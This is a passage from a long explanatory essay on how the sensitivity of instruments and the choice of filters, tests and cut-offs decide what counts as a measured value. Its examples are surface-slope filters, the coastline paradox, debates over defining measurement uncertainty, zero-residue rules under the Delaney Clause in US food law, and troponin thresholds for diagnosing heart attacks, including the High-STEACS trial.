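of a wave of length λ. With a cut-off of 8 µm, the 5 µm ripple keeps 17 per cent of its amplitude, and the slope of the example profile comes out at 0.031. With a cut-off of 2.5 µm, the ripple keeps 84 per cent and the slope is 0.150. (An L-filter with a cut-off of 2.5 mm would leave both waves practically untouched.) Either S-filter wipes out the 0.05 µm ripple almost completely. Any instrument that resolves detail well below the cut-off should therefore report the same slope, and a better one will only confirm it.

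The limit of 0.05 now has a definite meaning, but it depends on the filter. This surface passes with the 8 µm cut-off and fails with the 2.5 µm one. Somebody has to decide which ripples matter for the part's function, as Mari's engineer had to with the piston.

An S-filter discards detail that a very good instrument could measure, while the cap on uncertainty that UKAS recommends for laboratories excludes instruments that are too crude. A complete specification probably needs both, since a surface measured with an instrument that can't detect the ripple would pass under either filter. But the filter discards detail even when it turns out to matter. If the 0.05 µm ripple wore out a seal, the part would keep passing until somebody changed the drawing.

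### The length of a coastline

A profile with steeper ripples is also longer. The larger wave alone makes the example profile 0.004 per cent longer than a straight line. Adding the 5 µm ripple makes it 1.6 per cent longer, and adding the 0.05 µm ripple as well makes it about 3.4 times as long as the line.

The mathematician and physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found this effect on maps. He set a pair of dividers to a fixed opening, walked them along a coast or frontier, and multiplied the number of steps by the opening. Shorter steps followed more bays and headlands, so the total rose. Richardson also noticed that neighbouring countries published different lengths for the same border. Spain gave 987 km for its frontier with Portugal, and Portugal gave 1,214 km. A treaty that required a guard post every 10 km would call for about 99 posts by Spain's figure and 121 by Portugal's.

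Benoit Mandelbrot took up Richardson's results in *How Long Is the Coast of Britain?* (1967). Over the range of steps that Richardson used, the length L followed a simple rule:

L = M s^(1−D)

Here s is the length of the step, M is a constant for each coast, and D is what Mandelbrot later called the coast's fractal dimension. A smooth curve has D = 1, which makes the exponent zero, so its measured length settles at M. For the west coast of Britain, D is about 1.25, so a ruler one-tenth as long multiplies the measured length by 10^0.25, or 1.78. A coast that measures 2,000 km with 100 km steps would measure about 3,560 km with 10 km steps and 6,320 km with 1 km steps. The coast of South Africa is much smoother, with D about 1.02, so a ruler one-tenth as long adds less than 5 per cent.

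A more detailed map gives a more accurate figure for an island's area but a longer coastline. The Koch snowflake, a standard mathematical example, starts as a triangle. Each step adds a triangular bump to the middle third of every side, which multiplies the perimeter by 4/3. After ten steps the perimeter is almost 18 times the original. If the triangle's area is 1, the area grows to 1.33, 1.48 and 1.55 over the first three steps and never passes 1.6.

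An inspector can report the sheet's thickness as a range that covers every place on it. An ideal fractal coast has no such range for its length, because a short enough ruler will exceed any upper limit. Real coasts stop following Mandelbrot's rule at some scale, but the tide moves the shoreline well before anyone gets down to measuring around grains of sand. Anyone who needs a coast's length therefore has to specify the tide and the ruler, just as the drawing specifies the filter.

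### One true value, or several

The question of whether the sheet has a "true" thickness has become part of a dispute about what measurement uncertainty means. *French on London and Bauer, and QBism* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of physics, reports that critics in the second half of the twentieth century argued that nobody can know a true value, and that many applications seemed to have no unique true value. In response to the second point, the GUM calls a unique true value "only an idealized concept" and defines uncertainty without one, as a parameter that describes the spread of the values someone could reasonably attribute to the measurand.

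JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a new introduction to the GUM, instead defines uncertainty as the doubt that remains about the measurand's true value after measurement. Possolo (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, traces this wording to a 2015 guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Several members of the committee's vocabulary group object to the new definition in *What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025). They argue that it treats uncertainty as a state of mind rather than a mathematical quantity, and ties it to a truth that nobody knows rather than to the values a laboratory reports. Their third objection, which applies directly to the sheet, is that "the true value" assumes there is exactly one. The definition therefore covers only measurands with no definitional uncertainty, and most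 everyday measurands have some. They would keep the older idea of a spread of reasonable values and widen "parameter" to "mathematical entity", so that it also covers results too complicated for one parameter.

Walter Bich, who leads the group responsible for the GUM, had already defended the new definition at a public webinar in July 2025. In *Measurement uncertainty*, Bich (2025) says that the old definition is too easily confused with standard uncertainty, which is only one way of expressing doubt. He adds that the new one also covers classifications, including those made by AI, and does not change how laboratories work. He keeps "the" value because the theory of estimation assumes a single one, though he concedes that this is controversial. For cases like the sheet, he cites a clause from the original GUM. Under that clause, if only a distribution of values can describe something, the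 measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution. For the sheet, these are the average thickness, 2.002 mm, and the standard deviation, 0.005 mm, each of which has a single value.

Mari and colleagues reply that people don't usually define everyday measurands so narrowly, and that requiring them to is usually inappropriate. They want the mathematics to adapt to the measurands.

For somebody writing a goal, Bich's approach seems the more useful. It forces the writer to decide whether the average or the variation matters, whereas a single uncertainty of 0.0054 mm doesn't show whether to buy a better micrometer or finish the definition. For somebody who has inherited a loosely worded goal, the older definition is more practical, because it gives a result straight away with an honest minimum uncertainty attached. But Bich's approach works only if the describing quantities themselves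 settle. The slope of a profile and the length of a coast have no single value until somebody names a filter or a ruler, whichever definition of uncertainty is in force. (Neither definition helps with a goal whose terms have no counterpart at all in a new model of the world.)

The committee has not resolved the dispute. In a background note for the webinar, JCGM wrote that its two working groups had agreed on the new definition, with "true" left out as redundant. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of its January meeting, records that they had agreed on ten related terms but not this one. About 450 people answered a poll at the webinar. Two thirds favoured the new definition, and half wanted more justification before forming an opinion, so some must have said both. The vocabulary group then kept the old definition in its draft of the fourth edition, which the committee sent to its member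 organisations for a vote.

ISO's ballot on the draft ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026. iTeh Standards' *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, a catalogue page with a sample of the text, lists the draft as unpublished. The sample keeps definitional uncertainty as a separate entry. According to the sample, the draft defines terms such as measurement error by reference values, of which true values are only one kind, to accommodate differing views. The committee has decided to hold any substantive technical comments from the vote for a later edition. If the members approve the draft, the official vocabulary and the official introduction to the GUM will define measurement uncertainty differently.

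## "No residue" in food law

An engineer can fix the meaning of a surface's slope by naming a filter on the drawing, but the US Congress left a similar choice open when it put a limit of zero into food law. In 1958 it required companies to prove that a food additive is safe before using it, and declared that no additive is safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The cancer rule is called the Delaney Clause, after Representative James Delaney. Congress passed similar clauses for colour additives in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968.

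Each clause is part of a broader requirement of safety. FDA takes "safe" to mean a "reasonable certainty of no harm". *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, a 1985 article in the magazine *Regulation*, says this has never meant zero risk. The agency can therefore set a tolerance for most hazards, but generally not for a substance that causes cancer.

Applying the clauses depends on what scientists can detect. Toxicologists have to find out whether a substance causes cancer, and chemists may have to find out whether food contains any of it. Both became much better at this after 1958.

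### Detection limits since the 1940s

In *Numbers, Numbers Everywhere* (1998), a critical account of chemical regulation, Felsot recalls that laboratories in the early 1950s could detect pesticides in soil and plants at parts per million (ppm), but few could detect anything at parts per billion (ppb), a thousand times less. By 1998, detection at ppb was routine, and detection at parts per trillion (ppt) was increasingly so. In *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation* (1985), the food lawyer Peter Hutt had already reported that some methods reached parts per quadrillion.

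| Period | What chemists could detect | In parts per trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s and early 1950s | Pesticides, at roughly 0.1 to 1 ppm | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 1977 | Acrylonitrile in a test liquid, at 10 ppb | 10,000 |
| 1979 | Acrylonitrile in a test liquid, at 0.1 ppb | 100 |
| Mid-1980s | Some substances, at parts per quadrillion | about 0.001 |
| 1990s | The weedkiller atrazine in well water, at 0.003 ppb | 3 |

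These figures are for different substances, so they show a general trend rather than the progress of one instrument. Even the best of them is well above zero. A litre of water with one part per quadrillion of DDT still contains more than a billion DDT molecules.

A detection limit is also a statistical choice. Chemists commonly measure a clean sample many times and set the limit three standard deviations above the average reading. A clean sample exceeds that limit only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But a sample that contains exactly the limiting amount will read below the limit half the time, so careful laboratories report a substance only when the reading is at least six standard deviations above the clean average. The limit also depends on what else is in the sample. Felsot's illustrative readings for DDT give a three-deviation limit of about 1 ppt in distilled water and 4.4 ppt in natural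 water, where other compounds interfere.

Felsot describes how lower reporting limits changed the results of well surveys in the American Midwest. When laboratories reported atrazine only at 1 ppb or more, they found it in 1 to 2 per cent of the wells. When they reported it down to 0.003 ppb, they found it in 46 per cent. Every well in the more sensitive survey met the drinking-water standard of 3 ppb, but nearly half would have failed a rule of "no atrazine found".

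### Acrylonitrile in a plastic bottle

In the 1970s, Monsanto and other companies made unbreakable drinks bottles from an acrylonitrile-based plastic. A little of the acrylonitrile always stays unbonded and can seep into the drink. A packaging substance is legally a food additive if a company can reasonably expect it to become a component of food and experts do not generally recognise it as safe. FDA therefore had to decide whether acrylonitrile would get into the drink.

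In 1975 the FDA allowed up to 80 ppm of leftover acrylonitrile in the wall of a bottle and 300 ppb in the drink. Two years later, after tests showed harm in laboratory animals, it moved to ban the bottles. At the hearing the manufacturers presented a new bottle with about 3.3 ppm in its wall. Tests that could detect 10 ppb found no acrylonitrile in the liquid, but the FDA banned the new bottle as well.

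FDA's commissioner offered two grounds and didn't make clear which one he was relying on. The first was that any two substances in contact will diffuse into each other to some extent, so some acrylonitrile must cross into the drink. The second was a projection from data. Bottles with more leftover acrylonitrile had released measurable amounts, and the commissioner assumed that the amount released was roughly proportional to the amount in the wall. For a bottle with 3.3 ppm in the wall, this implied that ordinary use would release an amount above zero but too small for the test to detect. FDA relied on its model of how acrylonitrile moves, not on a more sensitive test, to treat a bottle that had tested clean as one that leaked.

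The manufacturers took the case to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), the court held that the physics alone was not enough, since it would apply to any contact between food and packaging. FDA needed "a fair degree of confidence" that more than an insignificant amount gets into food. But the amount could be too small to detect if the agency predicted it from reliable data.

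The judges also noticed that FDA's projection could be tested. For a bottle with 3.7 ppm in its wall, FDA predicted 14 ppb in the liquid after 90 days at 120 °F (49 °C) and 27 ppb after 180 days, both above the detection limit. The judges asked the parties whether anyone had run such tests. The replies showed that chemists could by then detect 0.1 ppb, and given the new data, the manufacturers stopped denying that the chemical leached from the 3.3 ppm bottle.

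Monsanto's expert now argued that a bottle with less than 0.1 ppm would release nothing, because the plastic holds such small amounts too firmly. The old test could not have settled this. If release is proportional, a bottle with 0.1 ppm should give

14 × 0.1/3.7 ≈ 0.4 ppb

after 90 days at 120 °F. A test with a limit of 10 ppb can't distinguish 0.4 from zero, but one with a limit of 0.1 can. The improvement that confirmed the leak from one bottle might therefore have cleared a cleaner one.

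The court held that the commissioner could disregard migration "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns" if he gave his reasons. In theory the definition of a food additive might cover a single molecule, but he did not have to apply it that way. The court sent the case back to FDA because the commissioner seemed to think he had no such choice. The manufacturers had also complained that FDA didn't examine other products so closely. The judges replied that the manufacturers could not object because the commissioner had "shifted the lens of his microscope to a higher power".

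### Why colours got no exception

In the next case, manufacturers added the substances on purpose, so nobody needed a sensitive test to find them. In 1986 FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. FDA argued that the law does not apply to trivial risks, and proposed to treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as trivial.

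For comparison, the cosmetics industry calculated that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk if the peanut contains the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the dyes' risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance".

The court relied mainly on the statute's wording. If FDA finds that a colour causes cancer in people or animals, the colour "shall be deemed unsafe". The agency has discretion in deciding whether a colour causes cancer, but not in deciding what follows from that finding. For all other hazards, the neighbouring paragraph requires FDA to consider how much of the substance people will encounter. The judges took this contrast as a sign that Congress had meant the cancer rule to be rigid.

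The record of the debate supported the same conclusion. In 1960, witnesses had asked a House committee to let scientists approve tiny amounts of a carcinogen that were probably harmless. The committee refused, saying this would weaken the clause. The judges also rejected the comparison with the bottles, because that case was about the definition of a food additive, and nothing in its opinion suggested that acrylonitrile caused cancer or that a Delaney clause applied.

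While the case was under way, FDA had also proposed that a dye with only a trivial risk to humans does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, even if it causes cancer in rats. The court saw this as the same exception in different words.

A rule this strict can make people less safe. The court gave the example of a manufacturer that replaces a dye carrying a cancer risk of one in 20 million with a dye that is poisonous in some other way and carries a risk of one in 10 million. The judges thought it might well be time to change the rule, but left that to Congress.

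The clause had also come to cover more substances as toxicology advanced. The cosmetics industry told the court that the number of known human carcinogens had risen from four in 1958 to 37 in 1978, when scientists also knew of more than 500 substances that cause cancer in animals. It warned that a rigid reading might eventually extend the clause to vitamins C and D. The court thought this exaggerated, partly because the law on food additives exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe.

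Better chemistry can also reveal traces of a carcinogen inside a dye. In 1984 another appeals court let FDA approve Green No. 5, which contained a tiny amount of an impurity that causes cancer in animals. The dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. FDA applied the clause to the dye, not to each of its ingredients, so finding a smaller trace of an impurity would not by itself have led to a ban. A more powerful animal test could still have led to one if it showed that the dye itself caused cancer.

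FDA postponed its decision on Red No. 3, a common food dye, for decades. In 1987 it was still examining whether the dye caused tumours in rats only indirectly, by affecting the thyroid gland, in which case there might be a safe dose. The D.C. Circuit declined to say whether the Delaney Clause would apply to such a dye. In January 2025, FDA revoked the dye's approval for food and swallowed medicines under the clause, while stating that the hormonal mechanism behind the tumours in male rats does not occur in humans. Scientists had learned to distinguish direct from indirect ways of causing cancer, but the legal category "causes cancer in animals" still covered both.

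FDA still applies the Delaney Clause. On 9 November 2026, it announced that it would revoke permission for certain uses of three solvents as colour additives or in making them. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026) reports that the agency cited both the clause and the industry's abandonment of these uses. One of the solvents is methylene chloride, which FDA had approved as a food additive in 1985 based on a risk estimate, despite the clause. Consumer groups complain that technicalities can still let carcinogens into food, according to Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*.

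### Meat from treated animals

Farmers gave livestock the synthetic hormone DES, which causes cancer. Treated animals clear the drug quickly, so their meat may contain no detectable trace by slaughter. In 1962 Congress therefore made an exception to the Delaney Clause for animal feed. FDA may approve a cancer-causing additive if it doesn't harm the animals and if "no residue of the additive will be found" in their meat, milk or eggs. FDA must prescribe or approve the test used to look for residue. The clause for animal drugs contains the same exception.

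Some legislators saw at once that this zero would depend on the test. Representative Leonor Sullivan reminded Congress that chickens treated with a supposedly safe hormone had been taken off the market, at a cost of $10 million, after new tests found residues in their skin. She proposed deleting the exception and lost the vote. Industry feared that officials would keep looking for more sensitive tests and withdraw existing approvals. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for FDA, had promised in 1960 that the agency would change a test only when new science clearly showed the need.

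For some years FDA nevertheless held that it should generally adopt the best test available. In 1987 it tried to define "no residue" by risk instead. It calculated the concentration of a drug in the whole diet that would give test animals a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million. It then worked out the matching concentration in each kind of food, and finally the matching concentration of a marker, a single compound that laboratories can measure in place of all the harmful residues.

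Suppose the safe concentration in the whole diet is 1 ppb, and beef makes up a quarter of the diet and is the only source of the drug. Beef may then contain 4 ppb. If the marker accounts for half of the harmful residue, the limit for the marker is 2 ppb. Under the 1987 rule, beef with 1.5 ppb of the marker counted as having "no residue", even if the approved test detected it. FDA explained that it had never been able to conclude that no trace of a drug remained.

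FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later asked government lawyers whether this was legal. The Department of Justice's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) concluded that FDA may reject a test that is too crude to detect residue at the risk limit, and that it doesn't have to adopt a more sensitive test whenever one appears. But once an approved test detects a residue, FDA can't call the result "no residue", however small the risk.

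The lawyers accepted that nobody could prove every molecule was gone, and that a law demanding such proof would be useless. The exception requires only that an approved test find no residue. In a footnote, they conceded that FDA could reach much the same result by approving a test that detects residues only down to the risk limit. They still thought the agency had to follow the procedure Congress wrote.

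FDA deleted its risk-based definition in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002), after a public consultation that drew no comments. *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), as amended to August 2026 in the government's online edition (eCFR), now defines "no residue" as a marker concentration below the approved test's detection limit, which is the lowest concentration the test can confirm. The risk calculation still applies to the test, whose detection limit must be no higher than the risk limit for the marker.

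The change affects how long a farmer must wait between an animal's last dose and slaughter. Suppose beef contains 64 ppb of the marker after the last dose and the amount halves every day.

| Meaning of "no residue" | Marker must fall to about | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 rule, with a risk limit of 2 ppb | 2 ppb | 5 days |
| Present rule, approved test detects 0.5 ppb | 0.5 ppb | 7 days |
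| Present rule, approved test detects 0.01 ppb | 0.01 ppb | 12.6 days |

Each tenfold improvement in the approved test's sensitivity adds 3.3 days to the waiting period, just as each tenfold improvement in the robot's sensor added a fixed time in the sealed room. FDA acknowledged in 2002 that some waiting periods might grow, but expected the cost to be very small. The present rule sets a minimum sensitivity for the test but no maximum. A drug company that submits a more sensitive test than required therefore gets a stricter limit, so it has a reason to submit one that only just qualifies.

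### Rules that name a test

Because FDA has to approve each test and publish it in full, the invention of a more sensitive instrument does not change what legally counts as no residue. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbids any residue of the solvent n-methyl-2-pyrrolidone in the uncooked edible tissues of cattle, "as determined by" an FDA method dated 26 September 2011. If beef passes this test, it meets the standard even if a chemist with a more sensitive instrument finds the solvent in it.

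Under FDA's guidance on contaminants, by contrast, the agency may act against a product at the smallest detectable level if nobody has set a limit for the contaminant. A more sensitive instrument can therefore expose an unchanged product to legal action. Naming a test prevents this, at least until the agency approves a new one. The named test fixes what counts as zero in law, roughly as a filter fixes what counts as the slope of a surface, but there is no counterpart here to the machinist's guard band, which allows for the uncertainty of a reading.

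A named test can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. In November 2023, FDA revoked the approved test for carbadox, a drug for pigs. In the agency's view, nobody had established how the marker the test measured was related to the residues that cause cancer. Without an approved test the exception can't apply, so FDA proposed to withdraw the drug's approval. The manufacturer, Phibro Animal Health, opposed the move. The dispute is about which compound to measure, so making the old test more sensitive would not have resolved it.

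### The pesticide reform of 1996

Pesticides could come under the Delaney Clause when food was processed. Officials set a tolerance for each pesticide on raw crops, and that tolerance also applied to processed food under what the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) calls a "flow-through" provision. If processing concentrated the pesticide above the raw tolerance, the residue became a food additive, and the clause prohibited it if it caused cancer. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows gave the example of a pesticide that is legal at 7 ppm in an apple but illegal at 8 ppm in applesauce.

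The EPA tried to exempt pesticides with trivial risks, but a federal appeals court refused to allow this in 1992, as the D.C. Circuit had for dyes. In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm for raw and processed food alike. Many newspapers reported that Congress had in effect repealed the Delaney Clause. Turner (1998) disagreed in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, and the clauses for other additives, colours and animal drugs did remain in force.

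Since 1996, finding a smaller trace of a pesticide in apple sauce has not made the sauce illegal, as long as the amount is within the tolerance. But officials still have to choose the tolerance, and they can lower it as instruments improve. Felsot complains that regulators sometimes set limits right at the edge of what chemists can detect. In the 1990s, EPA's guideline for DDT in rivers and lakes was 1 ppt, while the lowest concentrations that government laboratories would report ranged from 1 to 50 ppt, so only the most sensitive laboratories could have checked whether the water met the guideline.

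### A deliberate zero or an accident?

Flemming defended the Delaney Clause because nobody knew how to find a safe dose of a carcinogen. He told Congress that people already encounter some carcinogens they can't avoid, which makes it all the more important not to add others on purpose. If science ever established safe doses, he would ask for permission to set tolerances. Delaney said that colours had no value except "so-called eye appeal". For these supporters, the zero limit was a decision not to accept any risk of cancer for the sake of colour, and a more sensitive test would only help to enforce it.

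Critics say the zero reflects what instruments could detect at the time. In an article for consumers, Michigan State University says legislators in 1958 were almost certainly not thinking of today's ability to detect 1 ppt with relative ease. Felsot adds that detecting a substance reveals little about how dangerous it is. By EPA's estimate of a safe daily dose, a 10 kg child would have to drink 500 litres a day of water containing 10 ppt of DDT before facing an appreciable risk. Hutt, who later represented the cosmetics industry in the dye case, welcomed finer detection but thought officials would have to set acceptable levels, since low levels of known carcinogens occur throughout the food supply.

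The legislative record suggests that Congress foresaw better tests. Sullivan warned of them in 1962, and the industry had raised the same point two years earlier. A panel of presidential advisers had also noted that the clause rested on an assumption about amounts "detectable only by the most sensitive analytical techniques". But legislators probably did not foresee the scale of the change. Going from 1 ppm to 1 ppt makes a test a million times more sensitive.

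Flemming's argument also applies better to some of these rules than to others. A manufacturer can obey a ban on Orange No. 17 exactly, by not adding it, and more sensitive instruments won't make the ban harder to obey. A farmer who has treated an animal can't guarantee that no molecule of the drug remains, so a rule against residues needs a test, and the test's detection limit becomes the amount that people may eat. Officials who approve the test accept some risk in exchange for the drug's benefits, even though the law still calls the result "no residue".

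## Heart attacks and more sensitive blood tests

Early blood tests for heart attacks used something close to a zero limit. A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, is the death of heart muscle because too little blood reaches it. Injured heart muscle releases troponin, a protein that helps the muscle contract, into the blood. According to the review *Cardiac troponins*, the first troponin tests were so insensitive that a detectable amount indicated substantial, irreversible injury. Today, a test counts as highly sensitive only if it detects troponin in more than half of healthy men and women. Treating any detectable troponin as a sign of injury would now class most healthy people as injured, so cardiologists needed a threshold between normal and raised levels.

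### The 99th percentile and the 10 per cent rule

The troponin cut-off is the 99th percentile in people without known heart disease, the level that 99 per cent of them fall below. Researchers would normally choose a cut-off by comparing test results with correct diagnoses, but Mills, Newby and colleagues explain in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, the current international definition, that no gold standard for diagnosing heart attacks is independent of troponin. Most blood tests use the 97.5th percentile, but cardiologists chose a higher one because many other conditions also raise troponin.

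A percentile shows only how common a troponin level is among people who count as healthy, whereas an engineer sets a shaft's tolerance by what the shaft has to do. *Cardiac troponin and defining myocardial infarction* calls the resulting cut-off artificial because manufacturers select their healthy groups differently. Some accept people under 30 with no apparent illness, while others use further blood tests to exclude people with hidden heart trouble. Better detection of hidden disease can therefore move the cut-off even if the troponin test stays the same. Small groups also make the cut-off less reliable, because in a sample of 300 people the top three or four readings determine the 99th percentile.

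A test also has to be precise at the cut-off. Laboratories express precision as the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of repeated measurements divided by their average. The CV generally rises as the concentration falls. According to *Myocardial Infarction Can Be Safely Excluded by High‐sensitivity Troponin I Testing*, US regulators require a CV of at most 20 per cent for reporting results, but experts have suggested 10 per cent at the cut-off.

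Suppose the cut-off is 28 nanograms per litre (ng/L) and a patient's true level is 20. With a CV of 10 per cent, the standard deviation is 2, so the cut-off is four standard deviations away and the patient almost never tests positive by mistake. With a CV of 25 per cent, the standard deviation is 5 and the chance of a false positive is about 5 per cent.

### A cut-off that followed the test

Many older tests could not reach a CV of 10 per cent at the 99th percentile, so hospitals that used them often set the cut-off at the lowest concentration where the test was precise enough. *Long-Term Outcomes in Patients With Type 2 Myocardial Infarction and Myocardial Injury* gives this reason for a cut-off of 50 ng/L on a test whose 99th percentile was 28 ng/L. *Identification of acute myocardial infarction in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes two other tests that doctors used in the same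 way.

| Test | 99th percentile (ng/L) | Lowest level with a CV of about 10% | Working cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche troponin T, older | under 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Siemens troponin I, older | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| Abbott troponin I, older | 28 | 50 | 50 |
| Abbott troponin I, high-sensitivity | 34 for men, 16 for women | 4.7 | 34 for men, 16 for women |

(Manufacturers do not standardise their tests against each other, so the figures are comparable only within a row.)

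In effect, the working cut-off was the larger of two numbers:

cut-off = max(P99, C10)

P99 is the 99th percentile in the healthy group, and C10 is the lowest concentration at which the CV is 10 per cent. While C10 is larger than P99, each improvement in precision lowers the cut-off, so more patients test positive. Once C10 falls below P99, greater precision no longer changes the cut-off. The high-sensitivity Abbott test has reached this point, with a C10 of 4.7 and a P99 of 16. The cut-off therefore has a lower limit, as does the speed at which police can issue a ticket, but the cut-off's limit shifts if manufacturers redefine the healthy group.

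Doctors often could not tell which of the two numbers they were using. *Hospital laboratory reporting may be a barrier to detection* examined reports from 649 US hospitals and found that only 16 identified a limit as either the 99th percentile or the 10 per cent level. In the US protocols covered by *Trends in Use of Biomarker Protocols*, use of the 99th percentile rose from 30 per cent in 2009 to 60 per cent in 2014.

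A test's precision also determined what counted as a change. Troponin rises and then falls after a heart attack, so doctors compare samples taken hours apart. The 2007 definition treated a change of 20 per cent as significant at concentrations where the CV was about 5 to 7 per cent, as *The Clinical Validation of a Common Analytical Change Criteria for Cardiac Troponin* recounts. With a CV of 6 per cent, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 6, or about 8.5 per cent, so a steady level would appear to change by 20 per cent or more only about 2 per cent of the time. With a CV of 3 per cent, a change of 10 per cent would be equally convincing. Mills and colleagues still treat a change of less than 20 per cent as a rough sign that an injury is long-standing, but they warn that the figure reflects only the imprecision of the tests.

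### The High-STEACS trial

An early reduction in the troponin cut-off seemed to help patients. *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women* reports that when doctors began to see results down to 50 ng/L instead of 200, repeat heart attacks and deaths halved among patients with small increases that had previously gone unrecognised. *Assessment and classification of patients with myocardial injury and infarction* summarises a later study of all hospital patients with raised troponin. Patients with ordinary heart attacks did better, but the lower cut-off more than doubled the number of patients found to have other kinds of heart-muscle injury, and their outcomes did not improve. Both results compare one period with a later one, so other changes in care may have contributed.

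*High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* (Shah, Anand and colleagues, 2018) reports the High-STEACS trial, which tested the next reduction. The trial covered 48,282 consecutive patients at ten Scottish hospitals. At first, every hospital used an older test with a cut-off of 40 or 50 ng/L. Five hospitals were randomly assigned to switch to the high-sensitivity test after six months, and the other five to switch six months later. This staggered, or "stepped-wedge", design helps to separate the effect of the test from general changes in care.

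The laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout, but doctors saw only one result. The researchers could therefore identify the patients whom only the new test would detect, including those whose doctors never saw that result. Identifying them matters because moving patients between groups can make both groups look healthier even when nobody's risk has changed. Suppose 100 patients are diagnosed with chest pain without a heart attack. Twenty have small injuries and a 13 per cent risk of a serious event within a year, and the other 80 have a 2 per cent risk, for an average of 4.2 per cent. Another 100 patients have heart attacks and an 18 per cent risk. If a new test moves the 20 into the heart-attack group, the first group's average falls to 2 per cent and the second's to about 17 per cent.

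Of the 48,282 patients, 10,360 had troponin above the 99th percentile on the high-sensitivity test. The older test had missed 1,771 of them, or 17 per cent. Their average age was 75, and 83 per cent were women. The old cut-off was the same for both sexes, so it missed women over a much wider range of troponin levels.

Physicians who did not know which test had guided treatment reviewed the diagnoses. Only a third of the reclassified patients had a type 1 heart attack, the ordinary kind, in which a clot forms on a diseased artery wall. Among patients the older test had already identified, 60 per cent did. About half of the reclassified patients had heart-muscle injury with no sign that the heart had been short of oxygen. Most of the rest had a type 2 heart attack, in which another problem, such as anaemia or a very fast heartbeat, leaves the heart short of oxygen.

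| Reclassified patients | Doctors saw the older test | Doctors saw the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 720 | 1,051 |
| X-ray examination of the heart's arteries | 4% | 11% |
| New anti-clotting drug | 9% | 18% |
| Median hospital stay | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year | 15% | 12% |
| Death from any cause within a year | 23% | 18% |

The fall from 15 to 12 per cent disappears once the analysis adjusts for hospital, season, date and the patients' characteristics. The adjusted odds of a heart attack or cardiovascular death were 1.10 times as high with the new test (95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.61). The result is compatible with anything from a 25 per cent reduction in the odds to a 61 per cent increase.

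### Why finding smaller injuries may not help

High-STEACS tested whether reporting small injuries to doctors helps patients, not whether treating those injuries does. Shah and colleagues estimated that only about one in ten reclassified patients received an additional preventive drug or an artery examination because of the new test. If the extra treatment halved those patients' risk, from 14 to 7 per cent, the risk for the whole group would fall only to 13.3 per cent. That is a fall of 0.7 percentage points, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of 4.4. Many of the patients were already taking heart drugs, and no randomised trial had shown how to treat injuries other than ordinary heart attacks.

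About 13 per cent of reclassified patients had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes within a year, compared with about 2 per cent of those without injury. Some of that gap is due to age, since patients without injury were 17 years younger on average.

A longer follow-up is more favourable. *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, an observational analysis of the same trial, found a lower risk of heart attack or death over five years among reclassified patients whose doctors saw the new test's results. It is unclear how much of this reduction was due to the test. Almost all of the fall in deaths during the first year was in deaths from non-cardiovascular causes, which heart drugs would not be expected to prevent. Closer attention to frail patients might explain that fall, but so might differences between the two groups.

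Shah and colleagues concluded that doctors should reconsider basing diagnosis on a percentile of healthy people. A better cut-off would still require a test precise enough to apply it, so the trial doesn't support going back to a crude test.

### Ruling heart attacks out

The new test had a clearer advantage for the much larger group of patients without injury. Their median stay fell from 7 hours to 4, and the median for all patients fell from 11 hours to 8. Shah and colleagues suggest that doctors sent people home earlier because they were more confident that the patients had not had a heart attack.

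A single troponin reading below the 99th percentile isn't enough to exclude a heart attack. When patients are tested on arrival at hospital, that cut-off detects about 90 per cent of heart attacks, and as few as 70 per cent among those who arrive within three hours of their first symptoms, because troponin takes time to build up. To exclude a heart attack with one sample, doctors need a much lower cut-off, which only a sensitive test can measure reliably. If the first result is inconclusive, they can repeat the test after an hour or two. During High-STEACS, doctors repeated it 6 or 12 hours after symptoms began.

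European guidelines from 2023 and American ones from 2025 both include these faster pathways. Some pathways use one cut-off for sending patients home and a higher one for identifying those at high risk, and keep anyone in between under observation. The in-between results are like readings so close to a shaft's tolerance limit that they can't show whether the shaft conforms. With these patients, though, a better instrument cannot remove all the doubt, because some arrived too early for the troponin to show.

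### Separating heart attack from injury

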